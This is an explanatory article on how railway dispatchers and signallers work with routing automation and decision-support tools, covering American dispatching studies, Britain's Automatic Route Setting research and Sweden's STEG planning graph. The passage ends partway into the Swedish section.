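# How railway dispatchers work with AI that proposes or reroutes trains

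## What dispatchers do and what a routing tool can change

A railway dispatcher decides the order, timing and routing of trains over an area. When every train runs to time, the timetable already settles most of these decisions. The dispatcher's judgement matters when a train runs late, a track closes or an extra train turns up, because the plan then has to change while trains keep moving, which railway staff call rescheduling. Some railways call the dispatcher a traffic controller or train operator. On many railways, a signaller sets the routes that let trains move, while a dispatcher, sometimes in another building, decides the wider plan. On others, including the American ones in this section, one person does both.

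Dispatchers use a traffic management system to see the traffic, forecast it and change the operating plan. Many of these systems now include decision support, which forecasts conflicts and may recommend solutions while a person decides. A conflict occurs when two trains will need the same piece of track at the same time or a train will reach a closed track. Some software also acts by itself, such as Britain's Automatic Route Setting (ARS), which sets routes from the timetable and chooses between late trains. American freight railways describe their tools as advice. *Freight Rail Dispatching Technology & Network Management*, a briefing from their trade association, the AAR, lists software that suggests routes, sequences trains and adjusts their timing, but leaves the decision to the dispatcher.

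### One late train

Suppose a passenger train is running twelve minutes late towards a stretch of single track. The timetable has it meet an opposing train at a place where one can wait while the other passes. Because of the delay, the trains can no longer meet there as scheduled.

Someone first has to notice that a train is late. *Understanding How Train Dispatchers Manage and Control Trains* (Roth, Malsch and Multer, 2001) describes how dispatchers did this at an Amtrak control centre in Boston in 1998. A wall display showed free track in white, track cleared for a train in green, occupied track in red and blocked track in blue, with the minutes of delay under each train's number. The delay figure changed only when the train passed certain points on the line, and it was wrong if somebody had typed in the wrong scheduled time. Between those points the dispatcher knew only that the train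 was somewhere in a section 5 to 20 miles long, where it could be standing still. Dispatchers therefore often learned of delays by listening to the radio. When a conductor radioed "OK out of New London" to the driver, for example, the dispatcher compared the time with the timetable.

The dispatcher then estimates when each train will reach the possible meeting places and chooses which one waits. Passenger trains normally go before freight and fast trains before slow ones, but a freight crew close to its 12-hour duty limit or slack in the timetable can change that order. One Boston dispatcher let an inbound train with no time to spare go ahead of an outbound train that was 15 minutes late but had plenty of time to recover further on.

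The dispatcher then clears the route, in Boston by touching a screen. Where a separate signaller does this, the signaller receives the decision as a changed plan or a telephone call. Either way, the command goes to the interlocking, a safety system that lets the signal clear only if the points (the movable rails, or switches) lie correctly and no conflicting route is already set. If the dispatcher has mistakenly asked for a path across the opposing train's route, the signal stays red. The interlocking does not assess whether a safe route is sensible, so it will clear a slow freight train ahead of an express if that is the command.

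### Why bad advice usually costs minutes

An accepted recommendation from a routing tool goes through the same interlocking as a dispatcher's own decision. Bad advice on signalled track therefore usually leaves trains waiting at red signals, and may jam a junction and cause missed connections. Many American locomotives also have Positive Train Control, an onboard system that can stop a train to prevent certain accidents caused by human error.

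This protection depends on equipment that detects trains and controls signals, and it is weaker where people have to do the equipment's job. In degraded working, when signals or train detection have failed, staff move trains on spoken or written authority. American railways run some lines this way every day and call them dark territory. The driver radios for permission to enter a section. The dispatcher blocks the section by hand, fills in a form and reads it aloud, and the driver must read it back before the authority takes effect. The dispatcher then relies on the driver to report that the train has left the section.

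Authority given by speech is vulnerable to error. *An Analysis of Freight Railroad Voice Communications*, by Chase, Multer and McInnis, examined radio traffic from three large American freight dispatch centres and found at least one error in 79 percent of the exchanges. Nobody noticed 95 percent of the errors, which suggests that people on the radio are a weak check on each other. The count covers communication errors in general, so it does not show how many could have hurt somebody.

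Track workers depend on the same kind of exchange. A maintenance crew asks for time on a named piece of track, and the dispatcher blocks that track to trains. The block protects the track the dispatcher entered, which may not be the track where the crew is standing. Roth and colleagues describe a dispatcher who overheard a flagman tell his crew to come out at a spot on the far side of a live line. The dispatcher set the signals to stop and called the flagman.

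The interlocking can keep trains apart and still leave road users at level crossings exposed. Some crossings have barriers tied to the signals, while at others the user relies on warning lights, a telephone call or eyesight. A person died at a crossing at Witham in England without two trains coming near each other. A routing decision changes which train arrives at a crossing and when. In Boston, a dispatcher who heard that someone was on a crossing could not always tell from the screen whether the train had already passed.

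The US Federal Railroad Administration concluded in the Federal Register (2024) that the vast majority of dispatcher tasks are critical to safety, with potentially catastrophic consequences if dispatchers perform them badly. This can be true even if bad routing advice only causes delay, because choosing between two trains on signalled track is only part of the work. The same person also grants track time and reads out authorities, so a tool that gives good routing advice could still do harm if it pulled attention away from the radio.

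### How experienced dispatchers manage

Roth and colleagues did a cognitive task analysis, which examines the knowledge and decisions behind a job. They spent five days observing dispatchers in Boston and at a Conrail freight centre in Pittsburgh, and interviewed three Boston dispatchers for about two hours each. The study is small and old. Boston's managers also picked highly experienced people who could explain their work, so the study describes skilled rather than average practice.

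Much of that skill is starting early. Dispatchers followed trains well outside their own territory and warned neighbours when trains would arrive out of order. They also listened to radio calls meant for others. One overheard the driver of a train carrying 500 or 600 passengers report a faulty locomotive to the mechanical department, and began working out options before anyone asked. Dispatchers also kept alternatives open. Before letting a freight train head for a yard where the switch failed about one time in five, a dispatcher considered whether other trains could get round the freight train if the switch failed. When a delay opened a gap, some called back a maintenance foreman they had refused earlier and offered the time.

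Dispatchers made their own tools so they had less to remember. Each kept a "cheat sheet" for the territory, with train times, planned meets, and the mileposts of streets and sidings. A clipboard held speed restrictions and notes from colleagues. During quiet periods, they filled in forms in advance and left only the time blank. Their workload was heavy. One dispatcher estimated 178 communications in an eight-hour shift, and another had 120 computer alarms waiting for acknowledgement, most of them about normal conditions.

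Local knowledge is harder to write down. A dispatcher once routed a passenger train around a slow inspection vehicle. The plan was sound on paper, but it brought the train to an unfamiliar platform and nobody had told the passengers. Boarding took so long that the train lost nine minutes and delayed another. Dispatchers also allowed for icy platforms and for whether a driver would make up time. A routing tool can account for these factors only if someone has measured them and entered the data.

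*Understanding How Railroad Dispatchers Manage and Control Trains*, a conference paper by Roth, Malsch and colleagues on the same fieldwork, treats dispatching as planning by a team spread across different places, which the industry neither taught explicitly nor supported directly. Private digital messages would relieve a crowded radio channel, but they would also remove conversations that dispatchers overhear and learn from.

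### Which part of the work the software takes

Human-factors researchers commonly divide the work a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. For the late train, the stages are locating it, forecasting the conflict, choosing which train waits and setting the route. A system can automate one stage heavily and leave the next to a person. A dispatcher who gets only a conflict alert still has to find a solution, while one who gets a recommended solution only has to decide whether to accept it.

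It matters which stage of a dispatcher's work a railway chooses to automate. *A Systems-Theoretic Computational Model of Human Performance* (Nneji and Cummings, 2024) summarises British research in which controllers handling an incident received an alert, searched for its context, made a plan and carried it out. Experts rated the search and the planning as hardest and carrying out the plan as easiest. Software that only sets routes on command therefore removes the step they rated easiest. In Boston, dispatchers repeatedly asked for more precise train positions, which would help them gather information, while the superintendent asked for a planning aid to test what a track closure would do or what would have happened "if train A had been held back".

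The label "AI" covers several techniques that can fill these stages, and they go wrong in different ways.

- Optimisation searches through possible plans for the one that scores best on a stated goal, such as the fewest total minutes of delay, within limits such as the safe gap between trains. It need not learn anything from data. Its plan can be excellent by its own score and poor in reality if the model leaves out, say, passengers walking to another platform.
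- Supervised learning fits a model to past cases with known answers, for example thousands of journeys and their actual arrival times, and then predicts new ones. It is least dependable in situations that the past cases hardly contain, which on a railway includes the worst disruptions.
- Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error, usually in a simulator, where each action earns a reward or a penalty. The result depends on how closely the simulator resembles the railway and on whether the reward captures what the railway wants.
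- Language models learn from large amounts of text and produce text. They could find a rule or draft a message, and they can also produce a fluent statement that is false.

Planning software of the first sort is not new. Roth and colleagues describe a Burlington Northern Railroad system that recalculated where trains should meet and pass when they deviated from the plan, and it was already in the literature by 1993. One dispatcher in their study wanted a computer that would give him the right operating rule when he typed in a term, which is closer to what people now ask of language models.

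### Workload, awareness and practice

Workload is the mental and physical demand of the job. Dispatchers with too much work miss things. *How Busy is Too Busy?* (Kramer, Johnson and Zeilstra, 2015) explains that people with too little to do also have trouble staying involved and understand the situation less well. An automation project that aims for the lowest possible workload may therefore reduce it too far.

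Railway researchers often measure workload with the Integrated Workload Scale, which its designers built for British signallers from words that staff used. Workers pick one of nine points on the scale while they work, which interrupts them less than a questionnaire with several scales.

| Point | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not demanding | The work makes no demands |
| 2 | Minimal effort | Very little effort keeps things in hand |
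| 3 | Some spare time | Active, with ample time for lesser jobs |
| 4 | Moderate effort | Demanding but manageable |
| 5 | Moderate pressure | Some pressure, still manageable |
| 6 | Very busy | Very busy, still able to do the job |
| 7 | Extreme effort | Full concentration needed to get everything done |
| 8 | Struggling to keep up | Very high demand, hard to stay on top of it all |
| 9 | Work too demanding | Unmanageable even with very high effort |

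Kramer and colleagues checked a Dutch translation of the scale by asking dispatchers in Groningen and two groups of students to rate each phrase from 0 to 150. The dispatchers' ratings rose by about 15 points with each step up the scale, so the steps are roughly equal and averaging scores across a shift makes some sense. Nobody was dispatching trains while rating the phrases, so the study tested only the wording.

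Nneji and Cummings built a simulator that measures workload without self-reports, as the share of a shift spent on tasks, using data from a control centre in Fort Worth, Texas. The chief dispatcher there had estimated that the commuter desk carried 75 percent of the centre's workload. In the simulation, the freight desk had the higher average workload in the morning, and he found that result reasonable too. Impressions of workload and time spent on tasks evidently measure somewhat different things. The simulator can also add AI assistants that make tasks 1.4 or 3.3 times faster, but those speeds are assumptions selected by the user, not evidence that an assistant would achieve them.

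Situation awareness is usually defined as perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending their significance and projecting their future state (Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta, 2025, *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*). A dispatcher may see the delay figure (perception), realise that the planned meet has failed (comprehension) and still not foresee that the waiting train will block the junction behind it (projection). A tool can show all of this on a screen without the dispatcher taking it in.

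*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic warning about that gap. Its examples are process plants and aircraft, but the reasoning applies to dispatching too. Designers automate what they can and leave people with whatever remains, including taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than usual, but skills fade without use, and people are slow to recall knowledge they rarely need. They also lack context. Plant operators who controlled by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, whereas someone called suddenly to take over has to act on very little information. Watching the machine in the meantime does not solve this. Bainbridge cites evidence that even motivated people cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. If the computer has the job because it decides better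 and faster, nobody can check its decisions in real time.

Dispatching differs from Bainbridge's cases in that a railway can usually hold trains at red signals while a person thinks, whereas an aircraft in flight cannot stop. But a stopped main line fills up quickly, and the delay spreads. Her point about practice still seems to apply. Boston trainees spent two weeks learning the screens on a simulator, then 6 to 12 weeks beside an experienced dispatcher, where they were expected to pick up the judgement. If software settles the ordinary meets, trainees see fewer of them worked out. Her argument doesn't establish whether dispatchers' skills really decline in this way, and that would need to be measured.

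She also warns about tools that only advise. In one experiment she cites, operators performed worse with computer help because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. She recommends that the computer make decisions by methods and at a pace that people can follow, even where another method would be more efficient.

### When to believe the tool

Dispatchers have to decide how much to check a tool's recommendations, because checking every one in full saves no work and checking none makes their approval a formality. Trust calibration is how well a person's reliance on a system matches how reliable the system is in that situation.

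In a hypothetical example, a tool makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are good and 10 are bad. Dispatchers are right when they accept a good recommendation or reject a bad one. A dispatcher who accepts all 100 contributes nothing and catches none of the bad ones, yet still gets a respectable score of 90. Three colleagues who each accept exactly 90 can score differently, depending on which 10 they reject.

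| Dispatcher | Good ones accepted | Bad ones accepted | Acceptance rate | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 | 10 | 100% | 90 |
| Rejects only the bad ones | 90 | 0 | 90% | 100 |
| Rejects a tenth of each | 81 | 9 | 90% | 82 |
| Rejects only good ones | 80 | 10 | 90% | 80 |

The last three range from 80 to 100 right decisions, although they all have the same acceptance rate. That rate equals the tool's reliability, so it could be mistaken for perfect calibration. If *b* of the 90 accepted recommendations are bad, the dispatcher has accepted 90 − *b* good ones and rejected 10 − *b* bad ones, which makes 100 − 2*b* right decisions. You can't work out *b* from the acceptance rate, so an evaluator has to report separately the share of good advice the dispatcher accepted and the share of bad advice the dispatcher rejected.

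A tool's reliability can also vary by situation. Suppose it makes 100 recommendations. Of the 80 that concern routine delays, 79 are good, but of the 20 made during major disruption, only 11 are. Although 90 percent of the recommendations are good overall, a well-calibrated dispatcher would accept the routine ones with a light check and examine the rest closely.

This is hard to measure on a working railway because someone has to judge which recommendations were good. Only one plan runs, so nobody sees what would have happened under the rejected one. Researchers can replay the case in a simulator or ask other experts, but both methods introduce their own errors.

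Perhaps for that reason, few studies go that far. Mancuso and colleagues reviewed research on how operators interact with AI-based decision support in control rooms, and analysed 25 studies in depth. Twenty dealt with situation awareness, 12 with trust and 7 with explainability, meaning whether operators can understand the reasons for an output. Few studies measured trust rigorously, and a typical method was to ask users how much they trusted the suggestions. Four of the 25 studies concerned electric power, four concerned nuclear plants and two concerned railways. One of the railway studies covered all three topics, and the other covered only trust. The search terms included "control room" and "decision support system", so the review may have missed railway work that uses other words, such as "dispatching" or "traffic control".

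## Britain's Automatic Route Setting: how signallers work beside an automatic router

Automatic Route Setting (ARS) sets routes for trains without anyone's approval, while a signaller watches and steps in when needed. It entered service at Liverpool Street in London around 1989, and by 2010 eleven British signalling centres used it. Signallers at these centres also decide the order of trains in their area, so they do much of a dispatcher's work.

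Balfe's 2010 thesis, *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems*, examined how signallers worked with ARS. Balfe visited signal boxes 89 times, interviewed ten people, watched signallers at work and ran a simulator experiment. She also spent three years working inside Network Rail, the company that runs Britain's tracks and signals. Network Rail part-funded the research and expected automation to help it cut its signal boxes from about 800 to 15. The thesis describes ARS as it stood in 2010, and later versions may differ.

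### How ARS chose between late trains

Each day ARS downloaded the timetable for its area. When a train arrived, ARS read the train's four-character identifier, looked up the routes the train would need and compared them with those of nearby trains. Two trains could conflict by using the same track, in the same or opposite directions, or by crossing each other's path.

Every ten seconds, ARS checked whether any train needed a route, aiming to keep two green signals ahead of each one. If other trains needed the same track, it compared the waiting train with each of them in turn. For each pair, it estimated a weighted delay, which is the delay caused by sending one train first, adjusted for factors such as the train's class, current lateness and later timetabled movements. ARS requested the route only if every comparison favoured the waiting train and the route was free. Otherwise, it repeated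 the calculation at the next check.

Suppose an express and a freight train approach the same junction. If the express goes first, the freight train waits four minutes, and if the freight train goes first, the express waits two. Say each minute of delay counts 3 for the express and 1 for the freight train. Sending the express first then gives a weighted delay of 1 × 4 = 4, and sending the freight train first gives 3 × 2 = 6, so the express goes first. If the freight train is already very late and each minute of its delay counts 2, sending the express first gives 2 × 4 = 8, so the freight train goes first instead. These numbers are invented, but one signaller complained of this result, with a heavy, late freight train crossing the junction while several expresses braked behind it.

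ARS could not show which route it would set next because it made each decision only at the moment of acting on it. A signaller could query why a train was waiting, and the explanation might be that another train had priority, but thirty seconds later the calculation could give a different result. One signaller trusted the explanation when ARS was holding a train until a certain time, but not when it was giving priority to another train. His rule fits the way ARS worked, since a timetabled departure time stays fixed while a comparison of delays can change every ten seconds.

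### What the calculation left out

Signallers called ARS "deaf and dumb". It received no telephone calls, so it could give priority to a broken-down train and hold others behind it. The signaller then had to work out which train was causing the jam and remove it from ARS. One signaller also wanted ARS to take account of temporary speed restrictions, which it did not do. Engineers had also designed ARS before the railway began to judge punctuality by whether trains arrived less than five minutes late.

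The timetable data also caused problems. If a planner left out a single code, ARS did not recognise the train and the signaller had to route it by hand. Signallers at older lever or button panels could fill such gaps without thinking, so planners had little reason to notice them. In one recorded case, the timetable data routed a train through track that engineers had closed for work.

Engineers had to set the weights separately for every location, and changing them later required expensive testing. Signallers therefore learned the quirks of their own workstation and corrected for them. They told Balfe that they only partly trusted ARS, but completely trusted the interlocking to keep ARS's bad choices from becoming dangerous.

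One centre had never paid to program the junctions. Its version of ARS followed the timetable without trying to resolve conflicts. The signaller Balfe interviewed there was the only one of the ten to praise ARS without reservation, and he found it very predictable. He is one person at one centre, but his case suggests a simpler router can be easier to work with, provided the signaller has time to make the harder decisions.

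### The signaller's controls

An interface primitive is a basic unit of interaction between a person and a system, such as an accept button. Automatic Route Setting (ARS) needed no accept button because it acted unless someone prevented it. Most of its primitives let signallers act before it did or stop it from acting.

| Control | Effect | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Set a route first | The signaller's choice takes effect before ARS acts | The signaller has to beat the next ten-second check |
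| Take one train out of ARS | The train's identifier turns from blue to pink and the signaller routes it by hand | One more train to remember |
| Give a train a stored path | ARS routes the train along a pre-programmed path | The train gets priority over all other traffic |
| Place a reminder on a signal | ARS cannot set a route to or from that signal | The same device protects people on the track |
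| Switch off a sub-area | ARS stops routing trains in one part of the workstation | The signaller has to route every train there |
| Query a train | ARS displays the train's timetable and why it is waiting | The answer may be unclear or soon out of date |
| Switch ARS off completely | The signaller sets every route | The area may be too large for one person to run by hand |

Signallers liked reminders best. In old signal boxes, a reminder was a metal collar that fitted over a lever to stop anyone pulling it while, for example, a crew was working on the line. On an ARS screen, the signaller moves the cursor with a trackerball to place a reminder over a signal. This still guards against the signaller's own mistakes, but it also blocks ARS. To send an express ahead of a freight train, a signaller could put a reminder in front of the freight train, let the express pass, then remove the reminder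 so that ARS would route the freight train as usual.

This was quick and affected only one place, but it meant the same symbol could mean either "people may be on the track" or "I want the express to go first". One signaller feared that colleagues were getting used to removing reminders to avoid delays, and might one day remove one that was protecting somebody. Balfe shared the concern and proposed a separate inhibitor, which would block ARS in the same way but look different. Signallers would keep a useful control, and reminders would again have only one meaning.

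Switching off automatic routing in a sub-area blocks more of the automation than a reminder does. One signaller on a quiet workstation preferred it because it took one click. On busy workstations, it could leave the signaller with a dozen routes to set at once, which may be why signallers there favoured reminders. How large a block is useful therefore depends on the problem and the traffic as well as the software.

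None of these controls let a signaller tell ARS "the express first, then the freight train". Signallers could use a reminder to forbid a move, but not to tell ARS what they were trying to achieve. Designers had provided contingency plans, ready-made diversions for a closed stretch of line, but Balfe found no signaller who had used one. Closures rarely matched the stored plans, and nobody dealing with a closure had time to look through a manual. She suggested letting signallers set the priority of individual trains, lock in a decision, or switch ARS between resolving conflicts and following the timetable.

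Rules about blame also affected how signallers used the controls. Railway managers generally held signallers responsible for delays, even when ARS had set the route, unless the situation was new. Most signallers accepted this, but one preferred not to step in when he saw ARS about to make a stupid move. If he stopped it, the resulting delay would count as his, so better controls would not have changed his mind.

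### Six signallers and a closed platform

In the interviews, signallers said ARS saved them a great deal of route setting, but several said it made disruption harder to handle. To test whether ARS made the job easier, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (*Impact of Automation*) studied six signallers from a large London signal box, all with at least five years' experience there. Each signaller worked the same busy timetable in three 30-minute sessions on a training simulator, with a different level of automation each time.

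At the highest level, ARS set the routes and decided which train went first. At the middle level, the signaller switched on "auto-routes", fixed paths that the system set for every train reaching their starting point. To send a train another way, the signaller had to cancel the auto-route and set another route. At the lowest level, the signaller set every route by hand. The order of the three sessions varied between signallers so that practice would not favour one level.

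Halfway through each session, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station. The signallers rated their workload aloud every two minutes on the nine-point Integrated Workload Scale. At the end, the simulator gave a percentage score for how well the trains had kept to the timetable.

| Level of automation | Workload before closure | Workload after closure | Rise | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
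| ARS | 1.77 | 3.69 | 1.92 | 84.8% |
| Auto-routes | 3.31 | 4.37 | 1.06 | 81.8% |
| By hand | 4.40 | 5.63 | 1.23 | 75.2% |

The published paper gives 5.52 for working by hand after the closure. The table uses the thesis's figure, 5.63, which fits the overall average of 5.02 that both documents report.

Signallers reported the lowest workload with ARS throughout. Even after the closure, signallers with ARS rated their work as less demanding (3.69) than signallers working by hand had before anything went wrong (4.40). On the scale's labels, signallers with ARS went from about "minimal effort" to nearly "moderate effort", while those working by hand ended up between "moderate pressure" and "very busy".

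The rise was steepest with ARS because the closure changed the job most. Signallers who had mostly been able to watch now had to keep ARS away from the platform, decide where each affected train should go and route it themselves. Signallers working by hand had already been routing every train, and their use of the trackerball did not increase. Balfe and colleagues suggest that part of the rise with ARS was the mental effort of catching up on the details of the traffic. Bainbridge described the same problem of sudden takeover in process plants, but it was milder here because ARS kept running the rest of the area.

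The reminders show that much of the new work went into managing the software. Signallers placed about 27 per session with ARS, 6 with auto-routes and 4 when setting routes by hand, although the same platform closed each time. They hardly ever switched off ARS in a sub-area.

Human-factors researchers call automation "clumsy" when it helps in quiet periods and adds work in busy ones. ARS still helped after the closure, but its advantage over working by hand fell from 2.6 points to 1.9. The later paper says the label could apply, but the numbers better fit the thesis, which concludes that the experiment gives no grounds for calling ARS clumsy.

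Neither document shows conclusively what happens in a serious disruption, because the researchers deliberately kept telephone calls to a minimum. When a real line closes, much of the work is answering calls from drivers, stations and managers, and having to block ARS at the same time may be what signallers complained about in the interviews. The closure also lasted only 15 minutes, while signallers normally work for several hours, long enough for delays to build up and spread.

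#### Why auto-routes did almost as well

Auto-routes could not choose between two late trains, but they brought performance to within three percentage points of ARS. Two of the six signallers scored higher with auto-routes than with ARS.

Automation probably raised performance by reducing the amount of clicking. Signallers set about 254 routes per session when working by hand, 81 with auto-routes and 31 with ARS. Moving from manual working to auto-routes saved 173 route settings and raised performance by 6.7 points. Moving from auto-routes to ARS saved another 50 and raised it by 3.0. Much of the benefit of automation in this experiment may have come from sparing people repetitive work, with the more sophisticated part of ARS adding less. Because the simulator gave only one score per session, the researchers couldn't tell whether the extra points with ARS came from before or after the closure.

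The difference in performance between ARS and auto-routes was not statistically significant, but six people are too few to show that the two are equally good. Scores varied less with ARS, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, compared with 5.0 for auto-routes and 4.0 for routes set by hand. A railway might value that consistency even if the average gain were small.

In a study of this size, the workload result can depend heavily on the method of analysis. Balfe's thesis found no significant difference in workload between ARS and auto-routes, but the later paper found one in the same experiment. The thesis treated the ratings as if they came from separate groups of people, whereas the paper compared each signaller's ratings with his own. The paper's method suits the design better because it removes differences in how people use the scale.

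The workload figures also compare levels of automation on the same stretch of railway, but in practice a railway may change the area each signaller controls when it adds automation. Balfe interviewed signallers at ARS workstations that had each replaced two to five older signal boxes. One signaller denied that ARS had reduced his workload, because management had used it to give him a bigger area. A railway can use the benefit to give its signallers spare capacity or to employ fewer of them. If it only reduces the number of signallers, they have less spare capacity to handle disruption.

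### What signallers do while ARS runs

Balfe used posture to judge how attentively signallers were watching their screens. She coded them as monitoring actively if they sat up and watched, and passively if they sat back and watched. In the simulator, signallers spent an average of 365 seconds of each 15-minute half monitoring passively with ARS, 236 with auto-routes and 22 when setting routes by hand. With ARS, passive monitoring fell sharply when the platform closed, as signallers sat up and began setting routes.

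She used the same codes in four working signalling centres, where she made 24 observations of 21 signallers, all with at least five years' experience with ARS. Each observation lasted 90 minutes from 4:30 in the afternoon, and every five seconds she recorded what the signaller was doing. No problems occurred in 13 of the observations and sizeable disruption occurred in only three, so the results mainly describe a normal afternoon.

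| Activity | Average share of time | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 48% | 16–73% |
| Quiet time, away from signalling tasks | 22% | 4–66% |
| Planning | 11% | 3–23% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1–19% |
| Communicating | 8% | under 1–21% |

Signallers spent 27 percent of the time monitoring passively and 21 percent monitoring actively. They usually monitored actively for about 13 seconds at a stretch, often between interventions. Passive spells lasted about 27 seconds and tended to alternate with quiet time, which included chatting, reading a newspaper and making tea.

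Signallers must still have been following the traffic when they sat back, because they often intervened straight after a passive spell. Nobody left the workstation for as long as three minutes. Balfe argues that experienced signallers adjust their attention to the demand, relaxing when little can go wrong and paying closer attention when a decision is coming.

The interviews show that signallers watched the approaches to junctions, because they could still change the order of trains there, and paid little attention to plain track, where trains could only go straight on. They also watched particular trains that ARS tended to handle badly. Some described keeping in mind how the screen should look the next time they glanced at it, so that they would notice a train that had failed to move.

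Balfe found no sign that signallers lost vigilance, which seems to contradict Bainbridge's warning about uneventful displays. But she recorded what signallers did and did not count what they missed. ARS also surprised them often enough to keep them busy. She suspects its faults helped preserve their skills, since they had to keep correcting it.

She also tried to measure situation awareness. At the end of each simulator session, the researchers switched off the screens and asked the signaller to recall where the trains were. Signallers remembered little at any level of automation, including when they had just routed every train by hand. They may not need to memorise what the screen always shows. Nobody had recorded the trains' true positions, so the researchers could not check the answers or determine from this experiment whether ARS weakens awareness.

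Eye tracking showed that signallers spent about 36 percent of their viewing time on the approach to the station with either form of automation, compared with 30 percent when working by hand. Automation may have freed them to look at the area where decisions were made. The recordings were rough, though, and only 11 of 18 sessions were usable.

### Does understanding ARS lead people to leave it alone?

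Signallers differed greatly in how much they intervened, even at the same workstation, at the same time of day and with nearly the same trains. To find out why, Balfe asked them to rate 19 statements on a five-point scale. The statements covered how reliable or competent ARS was, and whether the signaller understood it, could predict it or trusted it.

The signallers' trust in ARS depended on how normally trains were running. Everyone agreed that it performed well in normal running, but they strongly disagreed that it did so during disruption. Most thought it less competent than themselves, yet only one of the observed signallers had chosen to work without it. They seem to have trusted ARS as a good assistant for ordinary traffic, which was reasonable given its abilities.

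Balfe then ranked the signallers at each workstation as high, medium or low on monitoring, intervening and quiet time, and compared the high and low groups' answers. She excluded repeat visits and two disrupted observations, leaving 19 signallers. Those who intervened less were more likely to say they understood how ARS worked and why it made its decisions. They also found it more predictable, reliable and informative, and trusted it more overall. Signallers with more quiet time found ARS easier to understand and had more confidence in decisions they were unsure about. The high and low monitoring groups did not differ on any statement.

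Earlier laboratory research had pointed to reliability and competence, but her team concluded that understanding may matter more once a system is in real, safety-critical use. The evidence is thin, but if the conclusion holds up, designers would do better to put more effort into explaining a tool's decisions and less into perfecting them.

Comparing nineteen statements across three groupings makes 57 tests. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about three of the 57 would show a difference by luck if no real differences existed (57 × 0.05 = 2.85). Nine tests showed a difference, but they are not independent. A person who generally likes ARS will tend to agree with many of the favourable statements, so a chance difference in general attitude between two small groups could produce several positive results together. Seven of the nine came from one comparison, between eight signallers who intervened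 little and five who intervened a lot. Under the strictest common correction for multiple tests, a result would need a probability below about 0.0009 to count, and the strongest had a probability of about 0.016.

The groups may not reflect stable habits either. One signaller happened to be on duty for two observations at the same workstation, and he intervened far more on one afternoon than on the other, although both days ran smoothly. A single afternoon is therefore a weak basis for calling someone a high or low intervener.

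Competence might also fail to separate the groups because everybody gave much the same answer about normal running, so that answer cannot explain why some people intervene more than others. Competence could still be essential. If ARS began making bad decisions in ordinary traffic, signallers would surely intervene more, however well they understood ARS.

Even a solid correlation would not show what caused it. Signallers who understand ARS may feel less need to intervene, or those who leave it alone may come to understand it by seeing more of what it does. Confident signallers may also both intervene less and claim more understanding. The questionnaire recorded whether signallers said they understood ARS, but did not test whether they did. And since the study did not measure whether each intervention helped the trains, it cannot show that signallers who intervened less did the job better.

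The interviews make the idea more believable. Signallers commented on predictability more than any other topic, and even those with many years' experience said ARS still surprised them. The nine-week signalling course did not cover ARS, so signallers learned about it informally from colleagues. A clearer system would probably help. A railway could test this by teaching a randomly chosen half of a group of signallers how ARS makes its decisions, then comparing the two halves' interventions and the resulting delays.

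### Design principles from ARS

Balfe drew twelve principles for automation from the literature and her own findings. She and her colleagues published ten of them in 2012, leaving out two about preventing and tolerating errors. Golightly and Dadashi list the ten in *How do principles for human-centred automation apply to Disruption Management Decision Support?* The last column gives Balfe's judgement of ARS in 2010.

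| Principle | What it requires | How ARS did |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | It works consistently | Very well |
| Competent | It performs correctly with the information it has | Well with punctual trains, poorly with complex conflicts |
| Visible | The information needed for decisions is available | Fairly well, though delays appeared on a separate system |
| Observable | It gives useful feedback on what it is doing | Very poorly |
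| Understandable | People can make sense of what it does | Poorly |
| Directable | People can steer it easily | Poorly, mainly through reminders |
| Robust | It copes with varied conditions | Poorly beyond minor delays |
| Accountable | The operator is responsible for overall performance | Awkwardly, since signallers could not foresee every decision |
| Proactive control | It helps people to look ahead | Poorly |
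| Skill degradation | It protects people's skills | No sign of loss |

Twenty-two human-factors specialists compared the twelve principles two at a time and ranked reliability highest and protection against skill loss lowest. They all worked at Network Rail or the University of Nottingham, the two organisations behind the research, and none took part as a signaller. Balfe still kept the principle on skill loss, because skills are more likely to fade as automation improves and people intervene less.

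The principles can conflict, because adding factors to the calculation might make ARS more competent but harder to understand. Balfe recommended considering simpler rules, such as following the timetable or taking trains in order of arrival. The good results with auto-routes support this recommendation for ordinary traffic. But simple rules leave every difficult choice to the signaller, and these choices are most frequent when the signaller is already busy. A railway that wanted simpler automation would have to staff its workstations for those periods.

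Golightly and Dadashi applied the principles to tools for managing large disruptions, where staff replan trains and crews across several organisations. They concluded from experience with ARS that staff need to see what the software proposes and why, early enough to intervene. Otherwise some will switch it off, which is a serious problem if the railway has sized their workstations on the assumption that the automation will be running. They also warned against tools that staff use only in emergencies, because staff will be unfamiliar with them. They argued from user requirements and past experience, and did not test a tool built on the principles.

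Balfe's research had some effect. By 2010 Network Rail had written a specification requiring automation to give more insight into its actions, and DeltaRail, which developed ARS, had adopted observability and directability as guides for future work. Her most far-reaching recommendation was to give signallers a planning graph, a diagram of time against distance on which each train is a line. Signallers could see a conflict coming, change the plan and leave the software to carry it out. The shared plan would give ARS the signaller's intentions and show the signaller what ARS was about to do.

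## Sweden's electronic planning graph: controlling trains by editing a plan

Dispatchers at Norrköping in Sweden had been running trains with a planning graph for two years when Balfe recommended one for British signallers in 2010. Their system is called STEG, from the Swedish for "control of train traffic by electronic graph". Researchers at Uppsala University developed it with the national rail administration, Banverket (now Trafikverket). Swedish dispatchers also set the routes, so the same person makes the plan and carries it out.

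### Planning instead of reacting

The research began in 1996, when Banverket wanted to know what made train traffic control difficult (Wikström, Kauppi and colleagues, *Designing a Graphical User Interface for Train Traffic Control*, 2006). Dispatchers then controlled signals and points on one system, wrote timetable changes on a paper graph, and had to consult several other systems. No single system showed the whole traffic situation. *Train Traffic Control By Re-planning In Real-time* (Wikström, Kauppi and colleagues, 2004) found that dispatchers worked out the situation in their heads from fragments of information and long experience. This took so much effort that they concentrated on gathering information instead of solving problems.

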